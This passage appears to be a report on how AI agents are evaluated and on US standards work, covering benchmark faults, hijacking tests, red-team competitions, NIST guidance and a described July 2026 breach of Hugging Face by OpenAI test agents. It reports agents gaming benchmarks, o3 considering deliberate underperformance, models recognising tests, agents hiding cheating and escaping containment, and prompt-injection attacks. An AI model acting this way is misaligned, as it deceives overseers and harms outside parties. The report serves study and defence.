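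Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found such behaviour in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, when they ran agents on many benchmarks through one shared system. They saw agents misuse credit cards in flight-booking tasks and look up the benchmark online instead of solving the task. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs, so a test report also needs to state the reasoning effort used.

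By late 2025, the project had collected about 25,000 trajectories from nine models on nine benchmarks. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes two of the shortcuts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came across the benchmark's page in a web search and took the answer from it. DeepSeek V3 couldn't open a file it needed to reproduce a paper's results, so it submitted a hard-coded value.

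Reading the logs can reveal errors in a benchmark's tasks. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer under a written company policy, and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the official answer contradicted the policy, in eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and the other eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

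The search began with tasks that agents almost always failed, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise the average. Still, the two averages imply that agents passed the 25 faulty tasks only about 1.6% of the time by this measure, so half of the benchmark measured very little of what agents could do.

The logs also showed a weakness that the scores did not reflect. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, although the two had roughly equal scores. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but an airline would want to know about a difference that large.

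SWE-bench Verified is good evidence that all this reading is necessary even when a benchmark is carefully designed, since three engineers had approved every task and dozens were still faulty. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reports that the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a guide to designing such tests, showed that small design choices can make results wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. An overestimate of that size would turn a true success rate of 30% into 60%.

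Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do in practice. They are replying to another objection, that only results matter and an agent deserves credit for finding a clever shortcut. An agent that finds the answer on the benchmark's web page can't use that shortcut for a customer's problem, because the answer won't be there.

Cost is a more serious objection, because trajectories can run to millions of words. Testers therefore use other AI models to read them, but those models make mistakes too. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) recommend trusting such a judge only if comparing it with at least 100 examples labelled by people gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 or more. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

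Trajectory grading can also repeat SWE-bench's mistake. A test that required a booking agent to search, compare and pay in a fixed order would fail agents that took a different but sensible approach, just as the `get_annotation` test did. A standard would probably work better if it let agents choose their own steps and only prohibited specific actions, such as charging a card without permission or sending a passport number to a site that doesn't need it.

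### Why asking a model about its behaviour is not enough

Many safety tests consist of describing a situation to a language model and asking what it would do, rather than running an agent. In one of them, TrustLLM, the model gets the role of a babysitter and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what an agent built on the same model would do. To predict the agent's behaviour from those answers, a tester has to assume that they match how the model behaves inside a harness, and that its behaviour in the situations tested carries over to the others it will meet.

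They give several reasons to doubt the assumption about harnesses. A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a few lines, while an agent must find them in a stream of emails, chat messages and files. In their example, a model answering a questionnaire reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would get the same news in a cheerful email about a software update, between a fire safety policy and a discussion of lunch. It would also have far more options than yes or no, and each action would change what it saw next.

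Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question still open. One study in Koch and Wellbrock's review of 24 sources offers some support. It found that models that refuse a harmful request in words do not reliably refuse to carry it out with tools. Questionnaires take little effort to run and may still be useful for studying a model's stated values, but a standard for agents shouldn't accept them as evidence of safe behaviour.

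### How many runs a claim needs

Agents often behave differently when given the same task twice. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop with more than 40 experts, points out that a single accuracy score doesn't show this variation. A standard therefore has to specify how many times to run each task and how to combine the results.

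Suppose an agent books a flight correctly with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it gets k bookings right in a row is

p^k

For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the chance of eight correct bookings in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Some benchmarks instead report the chance of at least one success, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for k attempts with success rate p. With three attempts and p = 0.7, the agent succeeds at least once 97% of the time but succeeds every time only 34% of the time. If a standard required "success over three runs" without specifying which measure to use, developers could report the higher figure.

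An average success rate isn't enough to calculate p^k for a whole benchmark. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. Both average 90%, but the first would get about 43% of tasks right eight times in a row, and the second would get 90%. The second agent is much easier to use safely, because its operator can avoid giving it the tasks it fails.

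So testers need to count successes task by task. Kirgis and colleagues use this formula:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs on task i, and cᵢ is the number of those runs that succeeded. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For each task, the formula gives the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, half of the possible groups of five leave out the failed run, so the task scores 0.5.

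Detecting rare but serious failures takes many more runs. If an agent misuses a card in a fraction q of bookings, the chance of seeing no misuse in n runs is (1 − q)^n. If none is seen, the usual practice is to find the q at which this chance falls to 5% and say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below it. When q is small, this upper limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

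A tester therefore needs about 300 runs without a single case of misuse to claim a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%. If one case occurs, the 1% claim requires about 475 runs. After only ten clean demonstrations, misuse could still occur in more than a quarter of bookings.

These figures hold only if the test runs resemble real use. They don't apply to an attacker, who will keep trying different hidden instructions until one works. They also don't correct for faulty tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, random error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, much less than the 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI found to be faulty.

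### When an agent knows that it is being tested

The statistics also fail if the agent can tell a test from real use. Apollo Research doubted its results for Claude 4.6 for this reason. Kirgis and colleagues describe another case, in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and wrote that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

Underperformance like this can make a model appear to be below a capability threshold when it isn't. In a safety test, the worry is instead that an agent will behave well only because it thinks someone is checking.

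Suppose that an agent misuses cards in 5% of real bookings, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misuse in only 0.5% of runs, and would have a 22% chance of seeing none in 300 runs. To allow for this, they would have to divide the 3/n bound by the share of tests that the agent does not recognise. After 300 clean runs, they could then claim only that the misuse rate is below 10%, rather than below 1%. If the agent recognised every test, more runs would not reveal the misuse.

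In practice nobody knows the recognition rate. The agent's reasoning gives some indication, and sometimes the problem is visible only there. In another case, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly, so its final answers looked like those of a model that had never considered it. But a model needn't write down everything that affects its behaviour, so a log with no sign of suspicion is weak evidence that there was none. More realistic tests should make recognition harder. Tabassi and colleagues also call for pilots with real users and monitoring after release, which testers could compare with their laboratory results.

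### Proposals for a common format

Outsiders can check an agent's trajectory only if somebody has recorded it in a usable form. Kirgis and colleagues want log formats that work across different tools, and want developers to release logs with their scores by default. A full log would contain the agent's instructions, the settings of its harness, every action and its result, and the reasons for the grade. Developers may object that logs expose trade secrets, private data or the answers to the test. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

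Wattamwar and colleagues' Evaluation Context Protocol is an early attempt at a shared format. It defines a small interface that lets any agent report its visible output, the tools it used and other information for auditors, so that the same checks can run on agents built with different software. They have released working code for four popular agent-building frameworks, but they describe the protocol as unfinished and have not yet run the experiments that would justify adopting it. Agreeing on what to log, and in how much detail, may take longer than agreeing on the interface, since Tabassi and colleagues list this question as one for further research.

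A public list of known faults in each benchmark, which Kirgis and colleagues also propose, would be much simpler. Such a list might have helped them, because they finished analyzing τ-Bench Airline before discovering that another team had already found many of the same errors.

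## The NIST programme for agent standards

METR's time horizon and SWE-bench became standards through use, without government approval. In the United States, an official standard would probably start at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards but does not regulate. A small unit that began as the AI Safety Institute leads NIST's work on advanced AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and left its main duties largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, when an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

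The center has done useful research on agents and written drafts quickly. But by late November 2026 it seems to have finished very little guidance on them, and none on how to test whether an agent can resist hijacking.

### Old attacks and new ones

The center published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the experiments, which used AgentDojo, an open-source test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task. While working on it, the agent comes across an email, file or web page in which the testers have hidden an instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the hidden task.

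The staff tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this particular model. They developed the new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured success on the rest, so the result couldn't come from tailoring an attack to the tasks used to measure it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target's environment.

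Both tests used the same agent. A fixed set of attacks overstates security because developers can train a model to resist attacks they have already seen, while a real attacker can study the new model and look for weaknesses specific to it. An old set of attacks makes vulnerable agents look safe, which is more harmful than an old coding benchmark that mostly fails to distinguish between good agents.

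Most hijacking tests, including AgentDojo, try each attack once. For five hidden tasks, the staff tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so the agent must have resisted some of the attacks nearly every time. Repetition helps an attacker most where the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and a test with one attempt can't distinguish an agent that varies from one that is reliably safe.

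The average also combined tasks that differed greatly in severity. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage. A third task, running a malicious program, was serious and often succeeded. A standard that only limited the average could pass an agent that refused to send the harmless email but still ran the program.

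### Results from a public competition

More recent models do better, but participants in a large public competition successfully attacked all 13 models tested. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with government and industry partners, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

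Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with the earlier 81%, which is the success rate of the single best attack. The competition's rates include every failed experiment by every participant, and many participants were beginners. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. At 0.5% per attempt, someone with 500 independent tries would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

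The competition also gave attackers some unrealistic advantages. They could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to make it take, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks within a single turn. They did not study attacks that adapt over several turns.

Their follow-up experiment is the best evidence against fixed attack sets. They tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. If a standard relied on attacks collected from weak models, Opus 4.5 would get a nearly perfect score, even though people who attacked it directly had broken it in a third of the scenarios.

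More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific knowledge was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on that test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. A developer's training methods seem to matter more, and a standard could influence those. Of the collected attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

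CAISI helped with the analysis and receives the attack data for its own tests, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The organisers have since repeated the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. These rounds are frequent enough to keep up with new models. However, a private company runs the competition, which produces a ranking rather than a pass mark.

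A formal standard could use the same approach by specifying the effort behind an attack instead of the attack itself. It might require a certain number of skilled red-teamers to make a fixed number of attempts against the current version of the agent and report the results for each type of harm. Two laboratories following it would get somewhat different results because some red-teamers are better than others, but both would be measuring the agent as it is now.

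### What NIST asked, and what it announced

On 8 January 2026, a year after the hijacking experiments, CAISI asked the public how to make agents secure. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems whose actions make lasting changes outside the system, and it excludes ordinary chatbots. CAISI asked about attacks through the data a model reads or learns from, backdoors deliberately built into a model, and models that nobody has tampered with but that threaten security by their own behaviour, for instance by gaming their instructions. This last category goes well beyond conventional security standards, which mostly assume an outside attacker.

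Many of the questions are about how mature methods are, in research and in practice, for having humans approve important actions, assessing a particular agent, and undoing what an agent has done. The agency would not need to ask all this if it were ready to write requirements. In its reply, Apollo Research recommended faster research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and on models that recognise when they are being tested.

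CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, three weeks before the deadline for replies. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides it into three pillars:

- helping industry to develop agent standards, and strengthening US leadership in international standards bodies;
- supporting open-source protocols for agents, which their communities would develop and maintain;
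- research on agent security and identity.

Only the research pillar is mainly about security. The other two are at least as much about getting agents to work together and people to adopt them as they are about security. NIST says it wants to cement US dominance in the technology. This is a reasonable aim for a trade department, but standards for connecting agents can widen the gap between capability and safety, as Tomašev and colleagues feared.

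NIST promised "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" in the months ahead, without naming any or giving dates. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a law firm's commentary, expects meetings, studies of gaps in existing standards and voluntary guidelines. It also claims that the launch turns agent risk into a compliance obligation, but this is an overstatement because nothing in the initiative is binding. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, more carefully notes that NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence purchasing rules and financial supervisors' expectations.

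CAISI also planned to hold listening sessions in April with people in finance, health care and education about what was keeping them from adopting AI. Participants had to apply by 20 March with examples from their own experience. NIST said the sessions would lead to "concrete projects", but it is unclear whether any have followed.

### Who an agent is and what it may do

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence handles the initiative's work on identity and published a concept paper on it in February 2026. An airline that receives a booking from an agent has to know which agent sent it and whom that agent works for (identity), verify both (authentication), and decide what the agent may do (authorisation). For example, a traveller might let the agent search freely but spend no more than €300.

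The concept paper starts from existing identity and access standards. According to Pillsbury, the project it proposes may end in a demonstration in a business setting. Comments closed on 2 April, and NIST has since started a series of blog posts on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October. Design principles are a step towards guidance, but a company can't yet use them to show that its agents are compliant.

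Industry hadn't waited. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is now a common way for agents to reach outside tools and data. Its first version left authorisation to developers. Later versions added rules and then changed them:

| Version date | Authorisation rules |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None in the core protocol |
| 26 March 2025 | First rules, based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the standard that lets an app act for a user without the user's password |
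| 18 June 2025 | Tool servers can leave the issuing of access tokens to a separate service, and each token has to be requested for a particular server |
| 25 November 2025 | A new way for a program to identify itself to a server it has never dealt with, and a way to ask for extra permissions when they become necessary |

The June change closed a security gap. A dishonest server that receives a token valid on other servers can use it there in the user's name. Companies including OpenAI had already adopted the protocol, so developers had to fix connections that people were using.

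In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and Block. The protocol went from first release to shared governance in 13 months, about a third of the time ISO normally allots to a single project. NIST's concept paper came two months later. The paper can still be useful, because authorisation was still optional in the November 2025 version of the protocol, and the protocol doesn't specify how much power a bank should give an agent.

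Better authorisation would not have prevented the hijackings in CAISI's tests. A hijacked agent has a valid identity and valid permissions, and it uses them on the attacker's behalf. Narrow permissions can limit the damage, since an agent with a €300 spending limit can't buy a €2,000 ticket. But if the agent had permission to send email, it could still send the traveller's passport number to a stranger. An agent standard would need requirements for both authorisation and resistance to hijacking, and NIST has not yet finished either set.

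### Guidance on running and reporting tests

NIST has made more progress on evaluation in general. In a post on measurement science, its staff wrote that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone show that the measurements are valid. Two documents from early 2026, one of them a draft, address this problem.

The draft, NIST AI 800-2, was published on 30 January 2026 and covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it guides testers through three stages: choosing an objective and a suitable benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST does not seem to have published a final version, but testers already refer to the draft. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes,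 cited it as a source of advice on testing agents.

*Agents IA* (2026), by the Swiss site DCOD, summarises the advice in French. Testers should record settings such as the model's reasoning effort and give each agent a fixed budget, for example 500,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), with input and output weighted differently. Without a limit, an agent could beat a better one by using more computing power. But a budget that is fair for short tasks could stop an agent halfway through a long one, so testers who want to know the most an agent can do should probably repeat the test with a larger budget.

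Another recommendation is to put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the benchmark's files. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the benchmark. This would have only partly addressed the problems with SWE-bench, because a model could learn the original fixes from the public projects without being trained on a file that contained the canary.

Princeton researchers commented to NIST that accuracy was necessary but not enough. They asked it to make reliability a separate objective, whereas the draft focuses on what models can do. That change would matter a great deal for agents, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can fail in very different ways, as the SWE-bench calculations showed. The draft also has a larger gap, because an automated benchmark is the sort of fixed test that makes a hijackable agent look secure. CAISI says it expects to write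 guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

NIST published the finished document, NIST AI 800-3, which is about statistics, in February 2026. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions the benchmark is supposed to represent. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, notes that the two can differ and need separate calculations.

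Suppose an agent attempts 50 booking tasks many times, always succeeding on 40 and always failing the other ten. Its accuracy on those 50 tasks is 80%, and more runs would add no information. But if the 50 are a random sample of all the bookings customers might request, its accuracy across all those bookings is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, and only testing more tasks would reduce that uncertainty.

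NIST recommends estimating the wider figure with a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly is given by

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution and uses the results on all the questions to estimate how widely they vary. METR's curve has a similar form, with the length of a task taking the place of d. NIST tried the method on 22 models and found that it often gave a more precise estimate of uncertainty than the usual techniques. All three benchmarks in that trial consist of questions rather than agent tasks, so the method still needs a trial on agents.

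NIST has also begun to run its own tests. In July 2026 it launched a programme that grades models on data that developers have never seen, which should prevent the memorisation that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme starts with models that interpret images and text. But because the data is secret, outsiders can't look for faulty questions the way OpenAI did with SWE-bench.

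### Finished guidance, drafts and plans

The status of the main items at the end of November 2026 was as follows:

| Item | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking experiments | January 2025 | Published research, with code |
| Request for information on agent security | January 2026 | Closed in March |
| AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | January 2026 | Draft; no final version apparent |
| AI 800-3, statistics for evaluations | February 2026 | Finished |
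| Agent identity and authorisation | February 2026 | Concept paper, followed by two blog posts |
| Incident practices for agent training and testing | October 2026 | Finished, voluntary |
| Further guidance on agent incidents | November 2026 | Plan |
| SP 2400-801, evaluating uplift | November 2026 | Draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

Of the two finished guidance documents, only *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is specifically about agents. NIST wrote it with two security agencies, NSA and CISA, after a serious incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to adapt its main incident guide to AI and to study how companies should monitor and log what agents do. This plan comes from a NIST report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. CAISI had also promised further types of evaluation guidance, including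 the draft on uplift, which means how much AI helps a person do something beyond their own knowledge. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the comment period on 24 November.

NIST can therefore publish a draft or a request within weeks, but finishing a document takes much longer. About nine months passed between the launch of the initiative and the uplift draft. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the length of tasks agents can do grew nearly fivefold in that time.

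NIST has started to consider how to tell whether a finished standard works. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a NIST proposal to judge each standard by a "theory of change", an explicit account of how it should produce its benefits. For a hijacking standard, the account might be that companies adopt the test, developers fix the weaknesses it finds, and fewer attacks on customers succeed. NIST could then measure each step.

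### Money, leadership and independence

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller gap, with the British institute receiving almost six times as much money and employing more than three times as many staff. The American budget hasn't changed in three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Yet in that time agents advanced from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours.

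A House bill would double the center's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the center required. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told Congress that the center needed more money and that the experts it wants can easily earn more at private companies.

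The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also been the center's acting director.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials and reports that testing continued internally. The halt was still in force when the Associated Press reported on it in November.

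The halt evidently does not extend to guidance, since the incident practices and the uplift draft both came out after it began. Some joint work is also still being published. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that in October Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center. But the public no longer gets reports comparing models. CAISI's earlier assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, found its models easier to hijack than leading American ones, which a business choosing an agent would want to know. Outsiders also can't check whether new guidance reflects what the center finds when it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers.

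Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Information reported a related plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies, or make technical judgements political. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The reported halt to publication gives this concern some support, though there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

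Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the center was moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Transformer's account of events before the change partly supports this. Transformer reported that the center had skilled staff but only a marginal role when the government restricted the release of several advanced models, because neither federal agencies nor companies had any legal duty to listen to it.

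Both readings could be right, since the center could gain influence over government decisions while telling the public less. That would do a standards programme more harm than good, because NIST cannot make anyone follow its guidance. Companies adopt it largely because they can examine the evidence and trust the people who produced it.

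## The Hugging Face breach and the US incident practices

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Three months later, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. That was fast for a government document, but much of its advice was already standard in computer security.

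### A safety test that became an attack

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs.

METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant each agent to run in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool that was not designed for communication, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The activity also reached one of OpenAI's research clusters, and agents concealed their attempts to cheat on the test. (The same article dates the hack to "between May and July", so it may include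 earlier activity.)

METR thought the agents attacked mostly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated for a similar purpose in METR's own tests, but that cheating only made a measurement unreliable. In July the cheating led agents into another company's computers.

Testing an agent for dangerous abilities is itself hazardous. To test whether it can carry out a cyberattack, testers have to give it suitable tools, a target and plenty of time, and they often remove the safeguards that would make the public version refuse. So the newest model, whose abilities nobody has measured yet, runs with the fewest restrictions. Keeping the safeguards on would make the test safer, but testers might then underestimate what the agent can do. Any standard that requires thorough testing therefore needs to require strong containment too, or companies will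 create new risks by complying with it.

### How long other companies took to disclose

Other companies besides OpenAI have also lost control of tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists similar admissions by Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and NPR reported that a Meta model had breached an outside firm. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, is the source for most of the delays described below.

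| Company testing the agents | Who was affected | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 3 days after the attack ended, by Hugging Face itself |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | 72 days |
| OpenAI | A separate case in Australia | 84 days |
| Google | Three companies | About four months |
| Meta | An outside firm | Public by 8 August |

These figures depend on the date from which they are counted. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests involved went back to April. If one of the breaches happened that month, it went undisclosed for at least three months.

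The delay was shortest in the only case that the victim disclosed. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If they are right, the public knows about only a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. Its most lasting contribution may be two definitions.

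In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and those actions break limits that its operator set on its task or put in place to keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, so an operator doesn't need to have written "do not attack other companies". The event counts even if it affects no outsider. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

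The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a conventional cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The July breach was both, but other control incidents might not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission.

The definition excludes anything an attacker caused. If someone hijacks an agent or builds a backdoor into its model, the agencies treat its actions as instructed.

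Three invented events show how this works. In one, a company asks an agent to look for weaknesses in a practice server. A mistake in the set-up leaves a hospital's real server within reach, and the agent breaks into it and copies patient files. This is a control incident even though a person's mistake made it possible, because the agencies expressly include agents that exploit human error. The hospital also has a conventional cybersecurity incident. If someone had instead entered the hospital's address as the target by mistake, the agent would have attacked the system it was told to attack, and the control incident label would fit much less well.

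In another example, a flight-booking agent reads a hidden instruction on a hotel's website and emails the traveller's passport number to a stranger. This is agent hijacking, not a control incident, so the company would handle it under its usual security procedures.

Finally, suppose that an agent in training tries to connect to the internet, a gateway blocks the attempt, and the agent returns to its task. This looks like a near-miss, because the control worked, unless the agent's instructions had forbidden the attempt. In that case the agent broke a limit, and the classification depends on whether the attempt was "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scores among their areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, two laboratories could see the same behaviour and report different numbers of incidents.

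### The ten practices

The practices follow the stages of an incident.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Organisation and staff readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before restarting agents |
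| Report | 8. Working with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public |

Most of the preparation is familiar security advice. Operators should give an agent only the access its task needs, run it on single-use infrastructure, and let it connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. But NIST, NSA and CISA also tell operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls, whereas companies usually design their security to protect their own software from outsiders.

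The agencies advise operators to test these controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. They say AI should do this only where an unexpected action couldn't harm critical systems, and they leave the testing of critical systems to future work. A power company therefore has no federal advice yet on using AI to test whether an agent could escape into its control network.

Under the practices, an organisation should assess the risks before starting a training run or a test, and senior leaders should allow it to go ahead only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. The practices set a standard for the management process but don't define what level is satisfactory, so an organisation whose leaders tolerate a lot of risk could still fully comply with this practice.

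For detection, a law firm's summary in the National Law Review describes monitoring at four levels: the model, the harness, the computer it runs on and the network. Operators should also plant canaries, which are traps that reveal when an agent is outside its permitted area. A canary could be a password that no legitimate task requires, so that any attempt to use it raises an alarm.

Monitors also need protection. Agents shouldn't be able to reach the monitoring software or its logs, and operators should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it, because many monitors are themselves AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to watch their test agents because there is too much data for people to read. The July breach supports his point, since a person reading one message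 a minute would need about 29 working weeks to get through the 70,000 messages. The agencies accept AI monitors but, as Johnson notes, warn against relying on them alone.

When something goes wrong, the operator should automatically stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and check whether those were involved. It should keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the test environment and a tamper-resistant log of the agents' actions, including attempts that the controls blocked. This evidence is especially important because agents' behaviour varies from run to run, so investigators may not be able to reproduce the incident. Participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. People should verify the key facts and cross-check them using models from a different family, presumably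 because a closely related model could share the agent's faults.

Recovery includes a practice the agencies call training-safe recovery, which has no real equivalent in older guidance. If an incident happens during training, the repair should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. If a developer penalises an agent whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the agent can avoid the penalty by ceasing to misbehave or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, and the training signal is the same in both cases.

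### Incident reports as a source of standards

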